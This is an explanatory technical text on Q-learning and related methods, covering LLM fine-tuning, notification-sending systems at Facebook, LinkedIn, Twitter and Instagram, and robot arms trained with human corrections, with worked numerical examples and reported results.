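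A reward model scores the finished reply, so the reward arrives only after the last word. One-step targets would carry it back to earlier words very slowly, as in the corridor with a single reward at the exit, so Brown and colleagues blend returns of different lengths. They trained billion-parameter models to summarise posts and answer messages. Their method matched PPO on the learned reward, and a language model acting as judge preferred its replies at every penalty strength. The judging used only 32 prompts per task, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

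Brown and colleagues also prove that their updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO. Their method uses fresh replies from the current model, without a replay buffer. The difference between Q-learning and policy gradients is fairly small here, and the method keeps little of DQN beyond the idea of fitting action values.

### Why policy gradients remain more common

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey from June 2026, describes value-based methods as an open direction with few studies so far. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) credits them with better use of data and, in some experiments, more stable training, but gives several reasons why policy gradients are the default:

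- A language model already assigns a probability to each next word, so it is a policy from the start. Q-learning needs extra design work to get values out of it.
- A program can have the model answer the same prompt many times and compare each reward with the average. This does much of the work of a learned value estimate.
- A separate value network is usually as large as the language model itself, which doubles the memory needed.

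Another common explanation is the number of possible actions. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) calls evaluating every possible output infeasible, and *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (November 2026) still gives the large action space as the reason for using policy gradients. This argument is strong if an action is a whole reply, but weaker if an action is one word, because a network can output 20,000 Q-values in a single run, as the 2019 chatbots did. The difficulty with single words is getting those values right when the log covers so few of them.

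Scoring many replies to the same prompt is also much easier with an automatic reward than with a live user, who can't react afresh to seven more replies after laughing at the first. A developer can train a reward model to stand in for the user, but the policy may learn to exploit it. Another option is offline Q-learning, which was designed to learn from logged data such as the user's single reaction. However, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, methods such as ILQL and conservative Q-learning are limited by what their data cover.

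## Phone notifications at Facebook and LinkedIn

Facebook and LinkedIn have applied Q-learning to logs of what people did after receiving a phone notification. These logs are much larger than the ones the chatbots had. Facebook publicly released its software for this, Horizon, in 2018. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2019) describes how the software works, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the paper the clearest public account of what a live product needs besides the learning algorithm.

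### Sending or dropping a notification

Facebook's systems keep producing possible notifications, such as news of a friend's post or an event. For each one, a DQN chooses between two actions, sending it and dropping it. The state is a list of facts about the person and the notification. The reward counts the person's interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. The program sends the notification if

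σ(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5.

The first version of the network learns from logs of the system it will replace. Facebook then tries it on a fraction of users, with some random choices, and retrains it every day on the data it has produced. In one live test, the new policy performed about as well as the old one at first and better over the following days, on a metric that Gauci and colleagues don't name. They think it improved because its training data came to reflect its own behaviour more closely.

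The reward for a decision may take hours or days to arrive. The program gives each decision a unique key and uses it to match the decision with later clicks and visits before training. This prevents the error that occurred in the corridor, where a reward was stored with the wrong step.

### Storing metrics instead of rewards

Horizon's log has no rewards in it. It stores several business metrics for each decision, and engineers choose a weight for each metric when they start training:

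r = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + …

Suppose a click has a weight of 1, a visit 0.5 and a sent notification −0.1. A notification that leads to a click and a visit has a reward of 1.4, and one that the person ignores has a reward of −0.1. If the engineers decide that people are getting too many notifications, they can change the last weight to −0.3. The two rewards become 1.2 and −0.3, and similar rewards in the log change in the same way, without anyone rebuilding the data.

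This solves the problem of old rewards when the company changes its mind, much as the Atari system did by scoring transitions with its latest reward model. It doesn't help when users change, because the log still contains last month's clicks.

### What a click model misses

Facebook's earlier system used supervised learning to predict how likely a person was to click on a notification or have a "meaningful interaction" because of it. It combined the predictions into a score and sent the notifications that scored well. The score left out effects that appeared long after the decision or that no single notification had caused. It also didn't account for what the person would have done without the notification.

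In a made-up example, the reward is 1 for each day a person visits, minus 0.05 for each notification sent. Anna opens the app nearly every evening and clicks on 40% of her notifications. Ben rarely visits and clicks on 10%. Ranking people by predicted clicks would put Anna first, but a notification raises her chance of visiting only from 94% to 95%, a gain of 0.01, which is less than the penalty. It raises Ben's chance from 5% to 15%, a gain of 0.05 after the penalty.

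Now suppose that each notification also makes Ben more likely to ignore later ones, so that sending lowers the value of his next state from 3.00 to 2.90. With γ = 0.99,

Q(send) = 0.15 − 0.05 + 0.99 × 2.90 ≈ 2.97

Q(drop) = 0.05 + 0.99 × 3.00 = 3.02

and dropping the notification is better. Bootstrapping brings the later loss into today's decision, but only if the state contains some trace of past notifications, such as how many Ben got this week. Otherwise the network can't tell the two next states apart. Horizon has a tool that looks for this kind of problem before training, by checking whether any feature both responds to the action and predicts the reward.

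Facebook also uses a controller that keeps adjusting the threshold so that the share of notifications sent stays close to the old system's. In Ben's case σ(−0.05) is about 0.49, so the program would still send the notification if the controller had lowered the threshold to 0.48. Because the controller determines how many notifications go out, the network mostly determines which ones. Raising the penalty for everyone would probably have little effect on the total while the controller is running.

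### LinkedIn's queue

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) is about LinkedIn notifications that can wait, such as a colleague's work anniversary. Each user has a queue of them, and every few hours a program either sends the top one or puts it back.

The old policy estimated how much a notification would raise the chance of a visit, and sent it if the relative increase was above a threshold. Tuning that threshold took one to three weeks of live tests. The replacement was a Double DQN that received a reward of 1 if the user visited before the next decision, and no penalty for sending a notification. It could still learn to wait for a better moment.

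To collect data, LinkedIn ran the old policy on a small percentage of users for a week and made some of the choices at random. The log had to include the probability of each choice. Both actions also needed some chance of happening in every state, because otherwise the log would contain no evidence about what happens when the old policy's decision is reversed.

### Judging a policy from the log

LinkedIn wanted to evaluate a new policy before any user encountered it. The usual method is to weight the logged rewards by the importance sampling ratio, which is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Deep COACH used the same ratio for old praise.

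The difficulty is that a policy makes many decisions in a row. Suppose the log took the old policy's preferred action 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time, with a decision every four hours, or 42 in a week. If a new policy disagrees with the old one on just five of them, the chance that a logged week matches it throughout is

0.95³⁷ × 0.05⁵ ≈ 1 in 21 million

so an estimate based on whole weeks depends on a handful of users with enormous weights.

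A simpler method weights each reward by the latest action alone. If the logged action was the unusual one, which had a probability of 0.05, and the new policy would also choose it, the weight is 1 / 0.05 = 20. These estimates vary much less, but they are biased because they ignore that the new policy would put users in different states (with fewer unread notifications, for example). Yuan and colleagues chose a compromise that also estimates how often each state would occur under the new policy. To make this feasible, they kept only the features that notifications can influence and grouped each feature's values into a few bins.

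They had good reason to check. In a simulator of the queue, they trained 128 Double DQNs on the same data with different settings, and only 38 did better than the policy that produced the data.

The estimates are more useful for ranking policies than for predicting results. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) compared one-step estimates with live tests of six policies. The estimates were consistently too high but generally rose and fell with the live results. The agreement was closest for the number of notifications (0.94, where 1 is perfect) and weakest for weekly active users (0.68), the longest-term of the four measures.

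### Results with live users

Prabhakar and colleagues worked on a second LinkedIn system, which also handles urgent notifications and permanently drops any it doesn't send. Its reward is a weighted sum of visits, predicted clicks and a penalty for sending. They tested a plain Double DQN and one with the conservative penalty on Q-values, both against a policy based on supervised predictions.

| New policy | Visits (sessions) | Notifications | Click-through rate |
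|---|---|---|---|
| Queue: Double DQN | +0.30% | −3.49% | +4.53% |
| Second system: Double DQN | No significant change | +7.72% | −7.79% |
| Second system: conservative Double DQN | +0.24% | −1.73% | +2.26% |

The plain Double DQN also reduced weekly active users by 0.69%, while the conservative version raised them by 0.18%. The plain version failed in one system after succeeding in the other, even though overestimation ought to be mild with only two actions, both covered by the log. The two systems had different rewards and baselines, and the simulator results suggest that settings also matter a lot.

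In the queue test, people also turned off a type of notification 4.37% less often. Most of that drop came from sending fewer notifications. The rate per notification fell by only about 0.9%, so there is little sign that people found the remaining notifications less annoying.

These were randomised tests on real users, which makes the short-term effects more believable than any result from a simulated trainer. But the companies ran the tests on their own products and chose what to publish. LinkedIn removed the scales from some graphs because it considered them sensitive, and Facebook reported a "significant improvement" from Horizon without giving a figure. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests without access to the same users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that field applications of reinforcement learning like these are rare and few are adequately documented.

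### Clicks and visits as evidence about people

A visit is a very noisy reward, because people often open an app for reasons unrelated to its notifications. Suppose a notification raises the chance of a visit in the next four hours from 20% to 21%. Measuring that difference with a standard error of half a percentage point would take about 13,000 examples each of sending and not sending a notification in similar situations. Prabhakar and colleagues reduced the noise by replacing observed visits with a model's predictions. The predictions have errors of their own, but in a live test the method produced 0.35% more visits with 1.44% fewer notifications.

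Even accurately measured visits may be the wrong thing to reward. In *Should I send this notification?* (2022), O'Brien, Wu and colleagues at Twitter point out that a person can open a notification without getting any value from it. They also explain that a program that rewards opens and ignores the future will send everything, because sending a notification always raises its chance of being opened above zero.

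Their own system modelled how people's willingness to open notifications changes after a run of opened or ignored ones. Its 33-day live test is good evidence about engagement as a goal, even though the system isn't a DQN. Removing Twitter's existing filter and raising the daily limit by two increased the number of notifications sent by 25%. The share opened fell by 15.5%, yet the number of daily users rose by 0.50%, more than under any other policy in the test. The best version of the new system sent 5.8% fewer notifications than the existing filter and raised daily users by 0.20%. A company that judged policies only by daily users over those 33 days would have chosen the policy that sent the most notifications.

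Over a longer period, sending fewer notifications may increase usage. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes an account by Facebook's data scientists of a year-long experiment that sent some users only a few notifications. Usage fell at first, then slowly recovered and ended up higher than with more notifications. The data scientists reported that satisfaction rose too. The account gives no figures, so the size of the effect isn't known.

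Most of these systems can't learn about an effect that takes a year to appear. With a decision every four hours and γ = 0.99, a reward a year away is discounted to less than a billionth of its value. A higher γ would help only if the data captured the effect. LinkedIn's log covered one week, which Yuan and colleagues name as a limitation. Bootstrapping can link short stretches from different users, but a week of data includes no users who have just had a year of fewer notifications.

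People rarely turn notifications off, which is the clearest sign that they are annoyed. O'Brien and colleagues tracked how many people kept notifications on, but so few changed the setting that none of the differences were statistically significant. Designers therefore add a penalty for every notification, as Facebook and LinkedIn did, or set a daily limit, as Twitter did. Both depend on the company's guess at how much an interruption bothers people. LinkedIn based its first weights on past experiments and on how each metric related to its long-term goals. When engineers gave predicted visits more weight, the learned policies sent more notifications. A penalty can reduce the number of notifications, but the remaining ones still go to the people whose activity they raise most, whether or not those people welcome the interruption.

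Choosing notifications by the effect they add removes some that serve no purpose. On Instagram, a model based on clicks sent many digests to active users who would have seen the content anyway. Meta (2022) reports that targeting the added effect instead cut the volume substantially with no decline in engagement.

### Notification systems in 2025 and 2026

LinkedIn has since found a replacement for Q-learning. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learns to predict the logged action from the user's recent history and the rewards that followed. In use, the network predicts the action that goes with a fairly high return for someone in that situation, at around the 70th percentile. The training targets are actions and rewards from the log, so there is no bootstrapping. However, the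 network accounts for rewards only up to a fixed number of steps ahead.

In a one-week test against the conservative Q-learning policy, visits rose by 0.72% and notifications fell by 1.68%, with no significant change in the click-through rate. The new network also used more than ten times as many input features, so the method may not explain all of the improvement. But Ocejo and colleagues had tried giving a larger Q-network the richer inputs, and couldn't get a stable, effective policy. They also report that Q-learning runs on the same data could produce policies that behaved very differently, so they had to train and test more than three times as many candidates. The rewards are still predicted clicks, visits and a penalty for volume.

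Instagram's models also still learn from clicks and time spent, according to Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025). It acknowledges that such models can keep promoting the same authors and products until notifications feel "spammy" and people switch them off. The remedy is to multiply a notification's score by a penalty for each way in which it resembles recent ones. If the score is 0.8, and the penalties are 30% for the same author and 20% for the same type of content, the result is

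0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.45

Meta says this reduced the daily volume and raised the click-through rate, but again gives no figures. The description doesn't mention Q-values or reinforcement learning, so the correction for fatigue is a rule engineers wrote rather than something the system learned from delayed rewards.

The Chinese video app Kuaishou tested a new system that uses generative models to choose its notifications. *HGenPush* (2026) reports 0.181% more daily users, a 1.577% higher click-through rate and 0.148% more time in the app, and all three of these headline results measure activity.

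## Robots trained with human corrections

LinkedIn's and Facebook's programs chose between two actions, and the chatbots chose among 20,000 words. A robot arm's action is usually a set of numbers that specify how fast to move and turn in each direction, so there are infinitely many possible actions. A DQN can't output a Q-value for each one. Even if each of six numbers had only ten settings, the network would need a million outputs.

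### An actor in place of the maximum

Most robot learners split the DQN's work between two kinds of network. The actor looks at the state and proposes an action. The critic takes the state and an action as inputs and estimates the Q-value. The target becomes

y = r + γ · Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), where a′ is the actor's proposal in s′

so the actor's proposal replaces the maximum over actions. The critic still learns from a replay buffer, and θ⁻ still belongs to a target network. The actor's weights move in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate of the proposed action.

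SAC and DDPG train an actor to choose actions that a critic values highly. They are related to DQN but are separate algorithms, and they share its weaknesses. The actor will find actions whose values the critic overestimates, much as DQN does when it takes the maximum over actions. Many systems therefore train two critics and use the lower estimate.

### HIL-SERL

HIL-SERL is the usual starting point for robots that learn from corrections. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* to train one or two robot arms to act from camera images ten times per second. HIL-SERL includes a small DQN for the gripper. The gripper can only open, close or stay as it is, so a separate critic, trained with the Double DQN target, chooses among those three actions.

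The reward comes from a person, but indirectly. Before training, the operator steers the robot through the task about ten times and clicks a button when it succeeds. In about five minutes this produces some 200 images of success and 1,000 of everything else. A classifier trained on these images then gives a reward of 1 when it detects success and 0 otherwise. It is a simple reward model, with an accuracy of 95% or more on most tasks. (One task was to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, and there a person judged every attempt.)

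The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot practise. When the robot gets stuck or is about to fail, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse. The robot carries out the operator's action instead of the actor's, and the program stores the result as an ordinary transition. The robot is not penalised for the takeover.

Demonstrations and corrections go into one buffer. The robot's own experience goes into another, along with a second copy of the corrections. Each batch takes half its transitions from each buffer, because the robot almost never succeeds alone at first and nearly all the early rewards are in the human data. In one memory card insertion task, training produced 32,000 transitions, while 20 demonstrations of about ten seconds each contained 2,000. If both were sampled uniformly from one buffer, demonstrations would make up about 6% of each batch by the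 end of training. Keeping expert recordings permanently in the replay buffer served a similar purpose on Atari.

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard (two arms) | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
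| Whip out a Jenga block | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials, so a policy with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The paper's abstract gives training times of 1 to 2.5 hours, but the timing belt task took six hours. The imitation learner had as many episodes and corrections as HIL-SERL in the first four tasks, but only demonstrations in the last two.

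HIL-SERL was also faster than imitation, averaging 5.4 seconds per task instead of 9.6, because its discount factor makes earlier success more valuable. On the memory card task, HIL-SERL averaged 4.8 seconds and imitation 8.3. With γ = 0.97 and ten steps per second, success after 4.8 seconds is worth about 0.24 at the start, and success after 8.3 seconds only about 0.08. Imitation learning doesn't reward finishing faster than the demonstrations.

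Corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot flipped the object every time, but it succeeded 48% of the time with the memory card and never with the dashboard. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it failed at all three tasks.

### Rescues that make mistakes look good

Luo, Xu and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because this inflates the Q-values early in training. Suppose the robot jams a plug against the edge of the socket. The operator takes over five steps later and gets the plug in after another 20 steps. At γ = 0.97, the return from the mistake is 0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.47, whereas it would have been 0 without the rescue.

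One-step targets can still produce this error early in training, although they should avoid it by using the value of the robot's next action, not the operator's, at the moment of takeover. The critic has been trained only on examples of the operator's action succeeding there. At first it barely distinguishes the two actions, so it gives the robot's action a high value too, and bootstrapping passes that value back to the mistake.

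Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, treat a takeover as a comparison between two actions. Their system, PACT, first looks for a stretch before the takeover where the robot seemed to lose ground, using a model of progress trained on the demonstrations. It then lowers the targets in that stretch by

w · max( Q(s, robot's action) − Q(s, operator's action), 0 )

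where s is the state at the takeover and w rises to 1 towards the end of the stretch. If the critic values the robot's action at 0.60 and the operator's at 0.50, the targets fall by up to 0.10. Once the operator's action ranks higher, the correction stops, even if both values are still much too high.

Across five tasks, PACT achieved an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. The largest gain was on assembly, from 10% to 62.5%. PACT also trains the actor directly to move towards the operator's action and away from its own, so the corrected targets may not account for the whole gain.

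### Max-Q Selective Imitation

When the only reward comes at the end, bootstrapping is slow as well as error-prone. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, don't use bootstrapping. Their critic learns to predict the actual return from each logged action to the end of the episode. A success therefore affects the targets for every earlier step as soon as the episode ends. In the 20-cell corridor with a single reward at the exit, one-step targets needed 19 target-network updates to do the same. Since no target contains an estimate, the runaway growth of the two-state example can't happen either, but the targets are noisier.

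The critic scores short sequences of actions, called chunks, instead of single actions. To train the actor, the program compares the actor's proposal with the logged action and trains the actor to imitate whichever has the higher Q-value. If the proposal scores 0.50 and the operator's correction scores 0.62, the actor moves towards the correction. If the proposal scores higher, the actor hardly changes because it already produces the target action. The actor can surpass the operator only by learning from the robot's own exploratory actions that turned out well. The rule never searches all possible movements for the highest estimate, which limits the harm from overestimation.

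On a real USB task, the method reached 99% success after 30 minutes of training, while HIL-SERL took five hours to reach 100%. A version without chunks reached 96% in an hour. In a simulated peg-insertion task, the times were 0.32 and 3.19 hours.

These comparisons somewhat favor the new method. They give the time at which each system reached its own best score, and the last percentage point can take a long time. In simulation, timing for the new method also started only at its first saved checkpoint. Still, the new method needed 4,386 training steps on the peg task while HIL-SERL needed 100,000, a gap too large for the timing to explain. It is unknown how much of the gain comes from the observed returns and how much from selective imitation, because Wang and Wang list that experiment as planned.

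Observed returns also make the rescue problem worse, because the 0.47 in the plug example becomes the training target for the mistake. The critic learns to estimate returns with an operator standing by, but the robot won't have one after training.

Rewarding progress along the way is another remedy for sparse success signals. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on more than 4,000 hours of video to judge how much further along a task one image is than another. With its judgments as rewards, success on four tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. Its training labels give the share of the remaining task that a move completes, so going halfway earns 0.5 and then going back to the start earns −1. A loop therefore loses reward, unlike the loops that people praised when they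 trained the simulated dog, though errors in the model's predictions could still create a loop that gains reward.

### ReF-HIL

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retains bootstrapping but uses human experience to constrain the critic. It uses implicit Q-learning, the method behind ILQL, to train a second learner on demonstrations, takeovers that ended in success, and failures that the operator has marked. For each state, this learner supplies a reference action and an estimate of that action's value.

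The estimate acts as a floor. If the main critic values the reference action below it, the critic pays a penalty:

penalty = [ max( reference value − critic's value, 0 ) ]²

If the reference value is 0.6, the critic receives a penalty of 0.16 for a value of 0.2 and no penalty for a value of 0.7. The critic can therefore learn higher values when the task can be done better than in the human examples.

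Takeovers affect the values separately. For up to ten of the robot's steps before each takeover, training pushes the value of the robot's action below that of the reference action by at least the task's small per-step penalty. Ten steps take this robot one second, which roughly covers the operator's reaction time. The operator can also mark a state as unrecoverable. Its target then includes only the penalties for the remaining steps and no reward for success. This lowers the value of the state itself, which a comparison between two actions can't do.

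Finally, a "fence" keeps the actor near actions that people have taken in similar states, because a new critic's estimates can be badly wrong for movements that nobody has tried. The actor can follow the critic freely inside the fence. Outside it, the program replaces the critic's estimate with a value below that of the reference action, and the value falls further with distance.

On five tasks, the robot reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, and its final success rates were between 91.7% and 100%. The hardest task was to route two cables in a fixed order:

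| Version | Final success on cable routing |
|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0% |
| Without the fence | 76.7% |
| Without the human-based corrections to the values | 46.7% |

The version without value corrections went wrong because its critic misjudged returns. After about five minutes of training, the critic's estimates along a successful run were off by 0.65 on average, mostly because it undervalued early steps. The full system's average error was 0.14.

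The fence didn't always help. Removing it raised success on gear assembly from 95% to 100%, though with 60 trials per version the difference could be chance. Episodes also became much shorter, which suggests that the fence was holding the robot to slow or inconsistent human habits. Adding an imitation penalty inside the fence hurt performance more. After about 70 minutes of cable routing, the robot with the penalty succeeded 45% of the time and the one without it 90%, in a single run of each.

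HIL-SERL scored between 0% and 16.7% in the same experiments, which is hard to reconcile with its perfect scores elsewhere, including in Wang and Wang's tests. The runs may have been too short, and the robot, tasks and operators were different. When an operator's skill is part of the training, a published baseline transfers to new experiments much less reliably than an Atari score does.

### EvoHIL

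All these systems depend on knowing when the task is done. A false success does a lot of damage because the program gives the full reward and ends the episode. The target is then 1 for a step that may have achieved nothing, and bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier steps. A classifier trained on images from one afternoon can start reporting false successes when the light changes.

*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps training the success classifier while the robot learns. When the operator confirms a success, that image becomes a positive example. All other images become provisional negatives, including those the classifier classified as successes. This keeps the classifier's confident mistakes from becoming positive labels that reinforce the same mistakes.

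Several safeguards limit sudden changes in the reward:

- The classifier has to be at least 95% confident on two consecutive images before it gives a reward.
- The program considers an updated classifier only if it scores above 92% on held-out images, averaged over positives and negatives.
- The classifier in use moves only a tenth of the way towards each accepted update.

The labels are still biased, because if the operator forgets to confirm a real success, the classifier learns that it was a failure. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim to measure only agreement with the operator's confirmations, not accuracy.

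In a task where a robot pushed candy, the updated classifier's agreement started near 95%, dropped whenever the scene changed, and ended near 96%. The original classifier's agreement fell to about 46%, below the 50% that guessing would give. In a longer task that involved putting away a medicine box, the updated classifier finished at 91% and the original at 40%.

EvoHIL doesn't change rewards already in the buffer, because Zhang and colleagues want the critic to have a stable history. The Atari system instead rescored old transitions with its latest reward model. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches. EvoHIL's buffer holds 200,000 transitions, more than five and a half hours at ten steps per second, so a false success could stay in it for an entire typical run.

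The full EvoHIL system also produces smoother movements, and after the live training it trains further on recorded images with artificially changed lighting. Under a strong change of light, it succeeded in 93% of trials on the candy task and 73% on the medicine box, compared with 20% and 15% for HIL-SERL. Without the updated reward, it succeeded in 70% and 47%. HIL-SERL had neither the relit images nor the extra training, so EvoHIL's lead over it doesn't show how much any single part contributed. Each result also comes from one selected policy.

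### What a correction adds to a reward

A reward of −1 marks an action as bad, but if the action is a set of six numbers, that rules out very few alternatives. A correction supplies a specific alternative and continues into states that the robot might not have reached by itself. It also implies that the robot wasn't doing well, since the operator stepped in. HIL-SERL uses the alternative but does not use this implied judgment, while PACT and ReF-HIL use both.

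A correction doesn't show how much better the operator's action was than the robot's, or exactly when the trouble started, and the operator's action may not be very good either. When the operator does nothing, the robot may be doing well, or the operator may be waiting to see whether it recovers. Systems like these therefore still need a success signal to learn which corrections were worth following.

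These methods also take a lot of a person's time. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the operator steered for 47% of the steps with HIL-SERL and 32% with PACT. Given the length of the runs, that is roughly 40 and 24 minutes per task, plus the time spent watching. In *CIDER*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a robot could learn each new task in 10 to 20 minutes but forgot earlier ones, even when old transitions stayed in the buffer. To prevent this, they kept a frozen copy of the previous policy and trained the new one to imitate it on old states. The robot then succeeded at all six tasks in every test, without further practice on the earlier ones.

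Operators are also inconsistent. One may step in early and another late, so the same action in the same state can lead to very different returns. *GAINS* (2026) estimates the whole range of returns and picks the action with the best low-end returns. Suppose one movement returns 0.9 half the time, when the operator steps in, and 0 otherwise, while another always returns 0.4. The first has the higher average, 0.45, but the robot picks the second because its lowest return is higher. In simulation and on two real robots, the method improved training efficiency over earlier ones and reduced unsafe exploration.

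That caution also applies to the robot's dependence on rescue, because the first movement is worth trying only if someone is there to help. Success rates recorded during training don't reveal this dependence, because the operator produces some of the successes. Zhang and colleagues therefore count any episode with an intervention as a failure. Luo, Xu and colleagues advise giving brief, specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore, but the robot then has to fail sometimes, which can break parts on real hardware.
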